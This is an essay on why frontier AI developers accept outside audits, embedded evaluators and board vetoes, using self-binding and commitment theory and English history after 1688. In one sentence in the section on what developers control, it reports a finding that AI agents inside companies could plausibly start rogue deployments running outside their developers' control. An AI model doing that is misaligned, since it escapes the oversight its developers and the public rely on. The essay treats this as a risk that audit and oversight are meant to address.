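# Why powerful AI developers accept outside audit and shared oversight, and whether the limits hold

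## What does it mean for a powerful developer to bind itself?

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave company computers, office space and access to its internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require narrow redactions. It is unclear what, if anything, Anthropic has given up by doing this.

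Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make most of the decisions about their own systems, but several have accepted outside testers, or boards and trusts with some power over management. Kings have similarly accepted parliaments, and governments have handed control of interest rates to independent central banks. These are examples of self-binding, or precommitment, in which an actor deliberately makes some of its own future choices impossible, subject to a penalty, or dependent on another's consent.

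### The idea of self-binding

It seems odd for a developer to bind itself. Most people would rather have more options than fewer, as the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster concedes in *Ulysses Revisited*, and they don't normally discard options or impose burdens on themselves.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling showed how binding oneself can be an advantage. He imagined a buyer haggling over a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows that figure, and so doesn't believe the buyer's claim that he will stop at $16,000. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $16,001, the house would then cost him $21,001 in total, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. The seller can see this, and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

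That buyer uses the bond against the seller. A developer that promises to behave safely is closer to what Schelling says about promises. Corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because few people would lend money to a company that no court could touch. Exposure to lawsuits lets the company make a credible commitment, which is a promise others have reason to believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off. Without some such device, the parties face a commitment problem: a promise would benefit both sides, but everyone knows the promiser will later want to break it. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, who would gladly promise silence but would have every reason to talk once free.

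Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. Most methods are ambiguous or only sometimes available, so whether an actor can bind itself depends a lot on the courts, contracts and audiences around it.

Elster came to the subject through weakness of will. His *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from the Greek hero who wanted to hear the Sirens' song and survive, and so had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. Rothwell (2017), in a thesis on constitutions, sets out the five conditions Elster placed on binding oneself:

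1. The early decision must aim at making a later decision more likely. A smoker who forgets his lighter has not bound himself.
2. It must take something away, so that the later options do not simply include all the old ones.
3. It must set off some causal process in the outside world. Resolving to be strong doesn't count.
4. The early step must meet less resistance than the later decision would have met without it.
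5. It must be an act, not an omission.

For companies, the most important requirement is that binding involve a process in the outside world. A chief executive who sincerely intends to halt a dangerous project has not bound anyone, but may do so by handing the decision to someone else.

Elster came to believe that he had taken the idea of political self-binding too seriously. Spinoza had compared kings who tell their judges to disregard unlawful royal commands to Ulysses and his crew (quoted in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound*, 2000), and many later writers have treated a constitution as a people tying its own hands. In *Ulises revisitado*, an essay in Spanish translation, Elster credits part of his change of mind to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this extreme but probably nearer the truth. He points to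 the French constitution of 1791, which barred the king from stationing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The deputies wrote that rule without the king, two years after he had massed soldiers around Versailles, where they were meeting.

Majorities can do the same to their successors. If 51% of an assembly favours strong property rights and expects to lose its majority soon, it can write those rights into the constitution and require a 67% vote to remove them. Elster also doubts that a society can bind itself in the way a person can. A person can put an inheritance into a certificate that nobody will cash for a year, but only international bodies with powers of enforcement can hold a society to its commitments from outside. He does accept some real cases, such as the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which set up a constitutional court that could strike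 down parliament's own laws.

I think the first point carries over to companies fairly easily, since a company, like a country, is not a single person. When founders write a limit into a charter, the people it restricts may be later shareholders or a future chief executive, and the founders may lose nothing they wanted to keep.

 Any announced limit therefore invites the question of whose choices it restricts.

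Elster's worry about the rope applies less to companies. *Parchment and Politics*, a Harvard Law Review article, examines what could restrain a popular president who would rather ignore a constitutional limit, as the ropes restrained Ulysses. Possible restraints on a company are easier to identify, because courts, counterparties and governments all stand outside it. Whether any of them can enforce a limit depends on the particular limit.

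### What a frontier developer controls

A frontier developer holds the weights of its models, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer also controls large amounts of computing power, which it can use to train new models or run many copies of an existing one. And it has unreleased internal models that outsiders cannot test and may not know exist.

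Two fears lie behind the claim that unchecked control of powerful AI is a catastrophic risk. One is that the developer loses control of its own systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning copies running outside the company's control. METR did not think the agents could make such deployments very robust, but it expected that to change within months. The other fear is that a small group in charge of the weights and the computers could use a huge AI workforce for hacking, surveillance or seizing political power, without needing the many human helpers who might once have refused. This second fear rests on reasoning about what such systems would make possible, while at least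 some testing supports the first.

Both dangers can arise before a product launch, so a limit that applies only at release leaves much of the risk unaddressed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that harm can arise even when a company never puts a model into an outward-facing system, and they want auditors to look at internal use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

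### From disclosure to a veto

People use "audit" loosely for almost any outside look at an AI company. These arrangements differ a good deal in how much control they take from the developer, and they can be set out in steps from least to most.

1. Publishing information. The developer tells the public about its models and its rules, often through a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Outsiders can read and criticise. The developer decides what goes in.
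2. Outside evaluation. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent work of this type as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability. The developer still chooses which model they see, and when.
3. Audit. An audit is an independent check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, based on evidence that includes non-public information. The auditor examines the company as well as the model.
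4. Embedded evaluation. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its staff, systems and records. The developer may keep a redaction right, which lets it remove specified kinds of information from the published report.
5. A veto. Somebody other than management can refuse permission to train, run or release a model.

Testing a model falls well short of auditing it, and METR declined to call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect any decision to deploy. With GPT-4, it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version. Audits also vary in how much assurance they provide, and Brundage and colleagues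 propose four levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing practice was at the lowest level and that the top two were not yet feasible.

Board oversight can rank near the bottom of these steps or at the very top, depending on the board's powers. Directors, or trustees who appoint directors, may have legal authority to overrule or replace management, which amounts to a veto. A board that only receives reports has little more power than any other well-informed reader.

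A legal duty, an obligation that a state imposes and can enforce, is not a separate step, because a law might require publication, a yearly audit or a licence before release. In each case the developer can no longer withdraw when it likes. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. METR's desks and laptops fit the comparison better than its authority does, since METR came by invitation and lacks the state power that a bank examiner has.

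So Anthropic has given up a good deal of control over who learns about its risks and who may speak about them, but nothing in the reported terms lets METR stop it from training or releasing anything. The access can still restrain the company, but only if customers, investors or governments, who do have power over it, act on bad news. An evaluator who shares an office with the staff, or hopes to be invited back, may also come to serve the company's interests, a problem known as capture.

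### Four questions for any limit

The steps describe how much a developer hands over. They leave out how firmly it has done so, and for that four questions are useful:

- What does the developer give up?
- Who can undo the limit, and how fast?
- What does a breach cost?
- Who would notice?

Schelling's bargaining examples show why each of the last three matters. The seller of the house could find the third party to the bet and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released, so a commitment is only as reliable as the person who can release someone from it. A pledge of reputation works only if it is public and others can observe the outcome. Loopholes weaken a commitment as soon as the other side can see them.

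A developer that cares only about its own gains and losses will keep a promise when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*, where *G* is what it gains from a breach, *C* is what it loses if caught, and *p* is the chance of being caught. A $100 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection would not deter such a developer from a breach worth more than $10 million. It also matters what the developer would lose by withdrawing from a limit it has accepted. If that loss is small, the developer can withdraw first and avoid a large penalty for breach.

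Three invented companies show how the answers can come apart.

Company A writes on its blog that it will give outside experts "appropriate" time to test every major model before release. It gives up very little, and it can quickly edit the post. It might lose some goodwill among customers and staff if it broke the promise, but a breach would be hard to prove because A decides what counts as appropriate and which models are major. Schelling gives a similar example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". A could make a much stronger commitment on the same blog by promising thirty days of testing, naming the testers, and publishing the date they received the model. Outsiders could then check whether A had kept its promise, which would put its reputation at stake.

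Company B signs a one-year contract with an audit firm. The auditors may read internal test results and interview staff, they publish a report each quarter, and either side can end the contract on sixty days' notice. B has given up some secrecy and some control over its public image. It can get both back in two months, or sooner if the auditors agree, and the public that the audit is supposed to protect has no say because it isn't a party to the contract. Suppose that shutting the auditors out costs B $5 million in damages but lets it release a model early for a gain of $200 million. B will shut them out and pay the damages, even if everyone notices. The auditors would certainly notice if B denied them access, but they might not notice if B withheld records they didn't know existed. Still, a year of honest access may make a longer and stricter contract possible. Schelling argued that splitting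 a large bargain into small ones lets each side test the other's good faith with little at risk.

Company C's charter forbids running any model above a stated level of capability, even internally, without the consent of a safety committee. Only a council of outsiders can amend this clause. If the law where C is incorporated allows this, C has given up an actual decision, and neither its managers nor its shareholders can take it back by themselves. They might still get around the clause by moving the work to a new company with a different charter, or by choosing a capability test on which their models always score just below the stated level. How much a breach would hurt C depends on whether anyone has the legal standing and the money to go to court. The arrangement is weakest at detecting breaches, because the council can guard the wording of the clause without knowing which models are running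 in C's data centres. Day to day, C's managers may have less to fear from the council than B's managers have from their auditors.

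## Why would anyone in control accept limits?

The founders of Company C gave outsiders the power to refuse them something they might one day badly want. Economists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why people in control do this. In most of these explanations, the actor gets something in return, such as a loan, a better price for its shares, or a legislature that does not interfere with it. What the actor hopes to get affects which limits it will accept and when it will try to escape them.

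### A promise others can rely on

Suppose a ruler asks to borrow 100 for a project that will turn the money into 150, and promises to repay 120. If he repays, he keeps 30 and the lender makes 20. But once he has the 150, he can keep all of it by defaulting. The lender expects this and refuses the loan, so the ruler gets nothing.

Now suppose a default would cost the ruler at least 120, perhaps because a court could seize his estates. He no longer gains by defaulting, so the lender is willing to lend, and losing that option leaves the ruler 30 better off than he was without the loan. A penalty of 100 wouldn't be enough, because he would still have 50 after defaulting, compared with 30 after repaying.

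This is the commitment problem that Schelling's kidnapper and prisoner faced, and it doesn't depend on greed or short-sightedness. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that it can arise even for a government that shares the public's aims and thinks about the whole future. In one of the paper's examples, society would do best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, it makes sense to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build these, but people who understand its aims will ignore the announcement and build houses, and the army engineers will then build the dams and levees. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if the government allowed copying every time, there would soon be few new inventions.

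Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that is best when the government announces it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though its aims haven't changed. In both examples, people act on a forecast of what the government will do later. By the time the government chooses, the houses are built and the inventor has spent the money, so a government that picks the best action at each moment ignores how that forecast influenced people's decisions. Kydland and Prescott therefore favour rules over case-by-case judgement, even when the judgement is good.

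Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how far a good reputation can stand in for a rule. In their model, a government bears this cost in each period:

*z* = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, *a* measures how much inflation hurts, and *b* measures how much the government gains from surprising people. Surprise inflation can lower unemployment for a while, and it shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon estimated that one extra percentage point of surprise inflation in 1981 would have cut the real value of US public debt by about $10 billion.

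Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 4. There are three possible outcomes:

- With no rule, the government treats expectations as fixed and chooses inflation of *b*/*a*, or 4%. People foresee this, so there is no surprise and no benefit. The cost is *b*²/2*a*, which is 8.
- With a binding rule of zero inflation, the cost is 0.
- If people believe a promise of zero and the government breaks it, inflation is again 4%, but this time it comes as a surprise. The cost is −8, a net gain.

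The government therefore gains 8 by breaking the promise. Barro and Gordon assume that after a broken promise people expect 4% inflation for one period, so the government loses 8 in that period. The government cares somewhat less about the future than the present, so it multiplies that loss by a discount factor *q*, a number below 1. The discounted loss is smaller than the gain, so nobody should believe a promise of zero inflation.

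A less ambitious promise can still hold. If the government promises some positive rate π, the temptation is (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − π)² and the later loss is *q*(*a*/2)[(*b*/*a*)² − π²]. Setting the two equal gives the lowest inflation it can credibly promise:

π = (*b*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*)

With *q* at 0.9, that rate is about 0.2%, close to the ideal. It rises to 1.3% with *q* at 0.5, and returns to 4% for a government that doesn't care about the future at all. So a patient actor can get much of what it wants from reputation alone, but an impatient one needs a court or some other outside enforcer.

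The result depends heavily on how long people remember a broken promise, which the model does not determine. If the government could restore its reputation at once, the fear of losing it would restrain nobody. The mechanism also fails if everyone knows when the last period will be, because a promiser has no future trust to lose in that period. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that a reputation breaks down less often when outsiders can monitor the policy closely.

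Limits are also weak in emergencies. Barro and Gordon expect high inflation in wars, because the gain from surprise inflation rises and governments discount the future more heavily. In a version of the model where that gain varies, a government does well to be unusually strict in calm periods, even if this causes a recession, because it then has more room for surprises when it needs them most. An actor that has kept to its limits through several quiet years may have been doing the same, so its record is only modest evidence of what it will do in a crisis.

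An AI developer has a motive to accept limits when it needs others to commit something first. A hospital may have to rebuild its records around the developer's model, or a government may have to share secrets with it. If the developer accepts limits to win them over, it should do so before they commit.

### Paying to be watched

Companies that sell shares have a version of the ruler's problem with their investors. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) begins with an owner who runs a company and holds all its shares. Every dollar he spends on a plush office costs him a dollar. Once he sells half the shares, the same dollar costs him only fifty cents, so he will spend more. Buyers know this and offer less for the shares.

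Suppose a company would be worth 1,000 with no spending on perks, but its owner, if he kept half the shares and had no oversight, would spend 200 on them. Investors then pay 400 for half of a company worth 800. The owner has 400 in cash, 400 in shares, and perks that he values at perhaps 150, for a total of 950. Now suppose he agrees to an audit that costs the company 30 and limits his perks to 50, which he values at their full cost. The company is then worth 920, and so are his cash and shares combined. The perks bring his total to 970, so he is 20 better off even after bearing the cost of the audit.

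Jensen and Meckling call a manager's spending on such guarantees bonding costs. They include audits by a public accountant and contract terms that restrict the manager's decisions. Those restrictions cost the company money because they also rule out some profitable deals. The original owner bears the expense of an audit even if investors pay the auditor, because they subtract it from what they offer for the shares. In a competitive market he also collects the whole gain from the audit, which gives him a reason to propose it himself.

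This works only if investors can judge fairly accurately what the monitoring will achieve and the contract is clear about what they may do. Even then, some waste remains, because the owner will stop adding oversight when another dollar spent on it saves less than a dollar.

A bigger gap in the case of AI is that investors discount a company only for losses they expect to bear themselves. A serious AI accident might mostly harm other people, and investors would worry about that harm only so far as lawsuits, lost customers or new laws cost the company money. A catastrophe could also cost far more than the company owns, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. So a developer that wants cheaper capital has good reason to pay for audited accounts and tests of its security against theft, but much less reason to pay for checks on very large harms to everyone else.

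### When silence looks like bad news

A developer may accept inspection because refusing would look worse. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the core of this argument in 1981, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews later research on it.

Suppose five companies sell products of quality 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Each knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the five numbers but not which company has which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every company keeps quiet, each gets the average, 6. The companies at 10 and 8 can earn more by publishing their quality, so they do. The average of the three silent companies is now 4, so the company at 6 publishes too. The average then falls to 3, so the company at 4 publishes as well. Only the company at 2 is still silent, and customers can infer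 its quality from that.

Companies end up disclosing information even when no law requires it, because customers assume the worst about those that keep it secret, a process economists call unravelling.

In real markets many companies stay silent. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, several of them strong. One is that disclosure costs nothing. If publishing costs 1.5 in the example, the company at 4 would keep only 2.5 by publishing but 3 by staying silent with the company at 2, so both stay silent. Another is that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. If they assume every silent company has the average quality of 6, the companies at 6, 4 and 2 have no reason to publish.

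There is experimental evidence that people make this second mistake. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders choose whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so they seem to have known that they could benefit from staying silent. Customers of AI companies rarely get clear feedback on catastrophic risk, so there is little reason to think they would do better than the receivers.

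Several of the other assumptions look doubtful for AI developers as well:

- The companies must know their own quality. A developer may not know what its model can do, and if it would have to publish the answer it may prefer not to look. Dranove and Jin give the parallel case of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose every finding.
- Quality must run along a single scale. A model might refuse to help with weapons and still behave badly when it works unsupervised.
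- Customers must be willing to pay for more of it. They may pay for a reliable product but not for protecting strangers.
- Customers must know how quality varies across the industry. Where they don't, one company's disclosure can frighten them away from all of its competitors too. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to reveal long-term harms, even if its own brand was less harmful than others.

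A company with good results today may also withhold them because it expects worse results later and doesn't want to create an obligation to publish those.

A careful company can also set itself apart by accepting a penalty that a careless rival would be more likely to pay. Suppose two developers can each promise to pay 100 if an outside tester finds a serious flaw. The chance that the tester finds one is 2% for the careful developer and 40% for the careless one, so the promise costs them 2 and 40 on average. If customers will pay 10 more to a developer that makes the promise, only the careful developer gains by making it. Economists call this signalling. Warranties can work the same way, although Dranove and Jin note that sellers seldom offer them where buyers can't judge quality even after using the product.

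When companies disclose information for these reasons, the best performers are likely to go first and to publish results that customers care about and can compare. Disclosure limits only what a company can keep secret, so it can still publish a bad result and release the product the next day.

### Moving before the government does

A technical director at the trade association for American home appliance makers said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998 working paper; journal article 2000) quotes him and also cites six large Wall Street firms that tightened their own controls on derivatives in 1995 to prevent legal restrictions.

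The model has three stages. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to organise and lobby for a law. If it does, the companies lobby back. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result. The public has to spend time and money to lobby, and the companies can take advantage of that.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4, leaving the public 6 better off. If the companies make a voluntary cut worth 6, the public has no reason to campaign and the companies avoid the stricter law. If the campaign would cost 7, a cut worth 3 is enough. If it would cost more than 10, the public won't campaign even if the companies cut nothing. If it would cost almost nothing, the companies would have to cut so much to prevent it that they may prefer to make no voluntary cut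 and fight the law.

So companies with this motive offer the least that will keep the public from campaigning. Maxwell and colleagues show that under certain conditions both sides still gain. The public is better off because it could still have campaigned and chose not to, and both sides save the cost of a political fight. The result depends on how each side's lobbying affects the other's, and on the assumption that companies cannot reverse a voluntary cut once they have made it. Without that assumption, a company could make its pledge, wait for the campaigners to disband, and then drop it. Campaigners who expect this would hold out for a commitment that is harder to undo.

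Each company would also like to leave voluntary restraint to its rivals and still benefit from the absence of a law. Maxwell and colleagues find that companies can forestall regulation in more circumstances when they coordinate than when they act separately, and suggest that competition law should let an industry agree on voluntary restraint.

The paper's evidence comes from US releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation limited them. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Membership serves as a measure of the threat of regulation, and the analysis allows for the possibility that environmentally minded people move to cleaner states. But places with many conservationists may also have more lawsuits, boycotts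 and employees who dislike pollution, so the pattern fits pre-emption without ruling out other explanations.

A 1986 federal law made companies report their toxic releases, and the public first saw the figures in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite later research which found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the news went on to cut emissions more than others in their industry. They interpret the cuts as a response to a greater threat of regulation. But managers could equally have been trying to win back investors and raise the share price, as Jensen and Meckling would expect.

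Timing is the clearest sign that AI companies accept limits to head off legislation. Voluntary limits should grow when a law looks likely and shrink when it no longer does. They should also resemble the law the companies fear, without its most expensive parts.

### Insurance against losing power

Governing parties sometimes tolerate courts that rule against them, even though they could pack the courts or ignore them. The most common explanation among political scientists is now that politicians who expect to lose office want protection from whoever comes next. Ramseyer (1994) gave an early version of this explanation in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, and Tom Ginsburg, a legal scholar who studied constitutional courts in new democracies, called it insurance.

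Suppose that without an independent court, a party gets 10 in each term it holds power and 0 in each term it doesn't, because the winner takes everything. With a court, it gets 7 in power and 3 out of power. If the party expects to win each election with probability *p*, it averages 10*p* per term without the court and 3 + 4*p* with it. The party does better with the court whenever *p* is below one half, so a party with an 80% chance of winning each election would prefer not to have one.

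At exactly one half the averages are equal, but the party gets either 10 or 0 in one case and either 7 or 3 in the other. A cautious party would choose the second. *When the Devil Turns …* (Stephenson, 2003) bases its explanation on competing parties that dislike risk in this way and use an independent judiciary to enforce mutual restraint.

However, the party in power today would gain 3 by ignoring the court this term. The prospect that its opponents will later do the same could stop it. A party with a 30% chance of winning each later election loses 1.2 per term on average if the court disappears, so restraint benefits it only if it cares about at least three later terms. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001), in *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?*, use repeated games of this kind, with parties alternating in office, to explain why judges have been independent under some elected governments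 but not others. They compare Japan in two periods with the United States.

*Interpose Your Friendly Hand* (Whittington 2005) offers a rival explanation of why elected leaders in the United States support a strong Supreme Court. Other officials often block the leaders' programme, and a sympathetic court can remove the obstruction. On this account, leaders may support a strong court even if they expect to stay in office for years, as long as the judges broadly agree with them. Support for an independent body therefore doesn't prove that its supporters are worried about the future.

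The same ambiguity arises inside companies. Founders who expect investors to push them out might hand some power to an independent trust as insurance. Founders who feel secure might set up the same trust with like-minded members to help them against investors now. Founders who want insurance should favor neutral trustees and rules that bind whoever is in charge, while those who want an ally should care most about who gets the seats. Rival developers would accept common rules as insurance if none were sure of winning. A developer that became confident of a lasting lead would lose this reason for restraint.

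### Keeping staff and allies

A leader needs other people to carry out decisions, and some of them could leave. Jensen and Meckling treat a company's relations with its employees as contracts with the same problems as its relations with investors. An engineer who turns down other offers to give a cautious developer years of work takes a risk similar to that of the lender who advanced 100 to the ruler, because the developer may later want to stop being cautious.

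Whether a company gains by breaking a safety promise depends on how many of its researchers find out. Suppose the company would gain 50 from the breach and lose 1 for each researcher who resigned over it. If only the ten people on the project learn of the breach, the company loses at most 10 and will go ahead. If all 200 researchers learn of it and 70 resign, the company loses 70, which is more than it gains. The leaders may therefore want a body that would tell all employees about a breach, such as a staff council or an outside reviewer whose findings everyone at the company can read, because without one they would struggle to recruit people who care about the promise.

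This works best when skilled staff are scarce and could easily work elsewhere. It weakens when they would forfeit a fortune in unvested shares by quitting, when they disagree about what counts as a breach, or when the company can replace them. Similar reasoning applies to partner firms or donors that chose the company for its principles, although there are usually fewer of them and they can share information more easily.

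A limit with this purpose should suit the company's insiders better than the public. Employees might get a protected way to report concerns and a full account of any safety decision, while outsiders get a short summary. A developer might also keep a rule that no customer has asked about, because the people who train its models would be upset to lose it.

### Distrust of oneself

Some people in control may believe that nobody, including themselves, should hold so much power alone. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would overcome his judgement, and he expected nothing from the crew in return. The founder of an AI company might similarly expect competition, money or admirers to distort her decisions when they matter most, and so give someone else the power to stop her.

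A founder who accepts limits because she doubts her own judgement also has to trust whoever enforces them more than her future self. If she trusts politicians even less than herself, she won't ask for a licensing law. She may instead set up a private committee and choose its members. That can be a weak limit even when her doubt is sincere, and from outside it looks much like an attempt to keep control.

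Humility is hard to test for, since an actor with any of the other motives has a reason to claim it, and a public statement of it is easy to make. Stronger evidence would be a founder accepting a limit before anyone asked for it, applying it to her own decisions as well as her successors', and keeping it after it had worked against her interests. Elster's deputies of 1791 would fail the second condition, because they wrote their rule for the king rather than for themselves.

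Jensen and Meckling describe a firm as a set of contracts among people who want different things, and a sincere founder is only one of those people. Her investors may have backed the same limit because they feared regulation. If she leaves, the limit depends on what she managed to write into the charter and on the motives of everyone else.

### What each motive should produce

A single arrangement can serve several of these purposes. An outside evaluator might reassure investors, impress a legislature and keep worried researchers from leaving, so we can't learn much about a company's motives just from knowing that it accepted one. We can learn more from the details, especially which risks the limit covers, when it appeared, and what was happening when the company tried to loosen it.

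| Motive | Limit it should produce | When the limit should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Making a promise believable | A penalty or outside veto at least as large as the temptation, in place before others commit money or secrets | In an emergency, or when the actor no longer needs anyone's trust |
| Getting a better price from investors | Audits and contract terms covering the losses that investors expect to bear | When the company no longer needs outside money |
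| Avoiding suspicion and standing out from rivals | Verifiable results on qualities that customers value, with the best performers publishing first | When results get worse, or when customers ignore silence |
| Forestalling regulation | The least restraint that keeps opponents from organising, preferably shared across the industry | When the threat of a law recedes |
| Insurance against losing power | Neutral rules and independent referees that bind whoever is in charge | When the actor becomes confident of staying in charge |
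| Keeping staff and allies | Limits that insiders can observe and invoke, with less for the public | When staff are easy to replace or cannot afford to leave |
| Distrust of oneself | Costly limits on the actor's own decisions, held by someone the actor cannot dismiss | When the founder leaves, or comes to trust the overseer less than herself |

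## When have rulers and states tied their own hands?

These motives are easier to test on limits old enough to have known outcomes. Four such limits are the English Crown's bargain with Parliament after 1688, the spread of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe, independent central banks, and nuclear inspection. They differ greatly in how much the ruler gave up and whether anyone could punish a breach.

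### The English Crown after 1688

Lending to the Stuart kings was a bad deal and often involuntary. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the loan came due, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal, then stopped paying interest too. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. They had little hope of winning in court, because the king could dismiss judges who ruled against him.

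In 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange invaded England, James II fled, and Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary. North and Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the resulting settlement made the Crown a borrower people could trust. The king could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent, make law by proclamation, or sack judges at will. Parliament also won the right to audit his spending. In return, William got regular tax revenue, enough to fight a major war against France.

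North and Weingast identify two penalties the Crown would face for a breach. First, its opponents had removed two kings in forty years, so a third king had reason to think they might remove him too. Second, from 1694 the government borrowed through the Bank of England, a private company formed by the government's lenders. If the Crown stopped paying interest, the Bank would have to stop payment too, and the government would lose access to the money it was currently borrowing.

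English government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, roughly 40% of national income. The Crown paid 14% on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6% and 8% by the end of that decade, and 3% in the 1730s. Heavy borrowing normally pushes interest rates up, so the falling rates probably mean that the Crown had become safer to lend to.

North and Weingast also made a broader claim, that private property as a whole became more secure. Later research has found little support for it. Gregory Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, reasoned that investors who fear confiscation demand a higher return, so returns should have fallen if 1688 made property safer. He found no such fall for land, houses, tithes and private bonds owned by charities between 1540 and 1837. *Institutions*, a draft book chapter, makes a similar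 point with farmland, whose real price barely moved in England between 1200 and 1349, whereas land near Ghent lost more than 80% of its value during the Dutch revolt. Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, accepts that English kings sometimes seized property, but judges that wealthy owners had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, also find no sudden gain in 1688. These findings don't contradict the narrower claim about lending, since lending to the king could be risky even when private property was secure.

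Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, also dispute the narrower claim. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. They conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reforms in the short run.

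Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that the interest rate is a poor measure of trust in a king. Charging a higher rate to a king who might not repay gives him a stronger reason to default, so a sensible lender lends him less, lends for a shorter time, or refuses. Nobody had willingly lent to the Crown for the long term before the Revolution, so there is no earlier long-term rate to compare. The amount lent is a better measure. Long-term debt stood at zero until 1693, then reached £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715.

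War is a rival explanation, and Hodgson thinks it drove most of the financial changes. It explains why William wanted to borrow, but earlier kings at war had wanted to as well, and Cox found that Parliament stayed involved after the fighting ended. In 1699–1700, when England was at peace, Parliament authorised loans worth 46% of the Crown's income each year, compared with about 5% under Charles II and James II.

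Cox also puts the restraint on the king somewhere more ordinary than the threat of deposing him. Parliament granted William the customs revenue for six months, then for another six, then for a year, then for four. Cox measures how much this mattered by discounting the revenue that Parliament could cut off and dividing it by the Crown's total income:

*T*(1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ / (*P* + *T*)

*T* is the yearly revenue that Parliament could end, *n* is the number of years before it could do so, *P* is the king's permanent revenue, and *r* is a discount rate of 10%. William had about £2.2 million a year that Parliament could end after one year and about £0.7 million that it could not. The £2.2 million is worth £2.0 million after discounting, or 69% of his total yearly revenue of £2.9 million. For James II, who held most of his revenue for life, the share was 7%.

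Parliament now had a reason to look closely at how the king spent its money. In Cox's view, its audits and spending instructions would have been pointless without a punishment to enforce them. Cutting off funds while an army was in the field was dangerous for everyone, so Parliament gradually settled on a safer penalty, forcing out the minister who had advised the king badly.

Parliament could break its promises too, and most of its members were landowners who could have cut their own land taxes by defaulting on the debt. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that creditors were safe only while their political allies were in power. Financiers made up perhaps 10 to 15% of the House of Commons, but they belonged to the Whig party, whose landowners voted to repay the debt in exchange for the financiers' support on religion, foreign policy and the succession.

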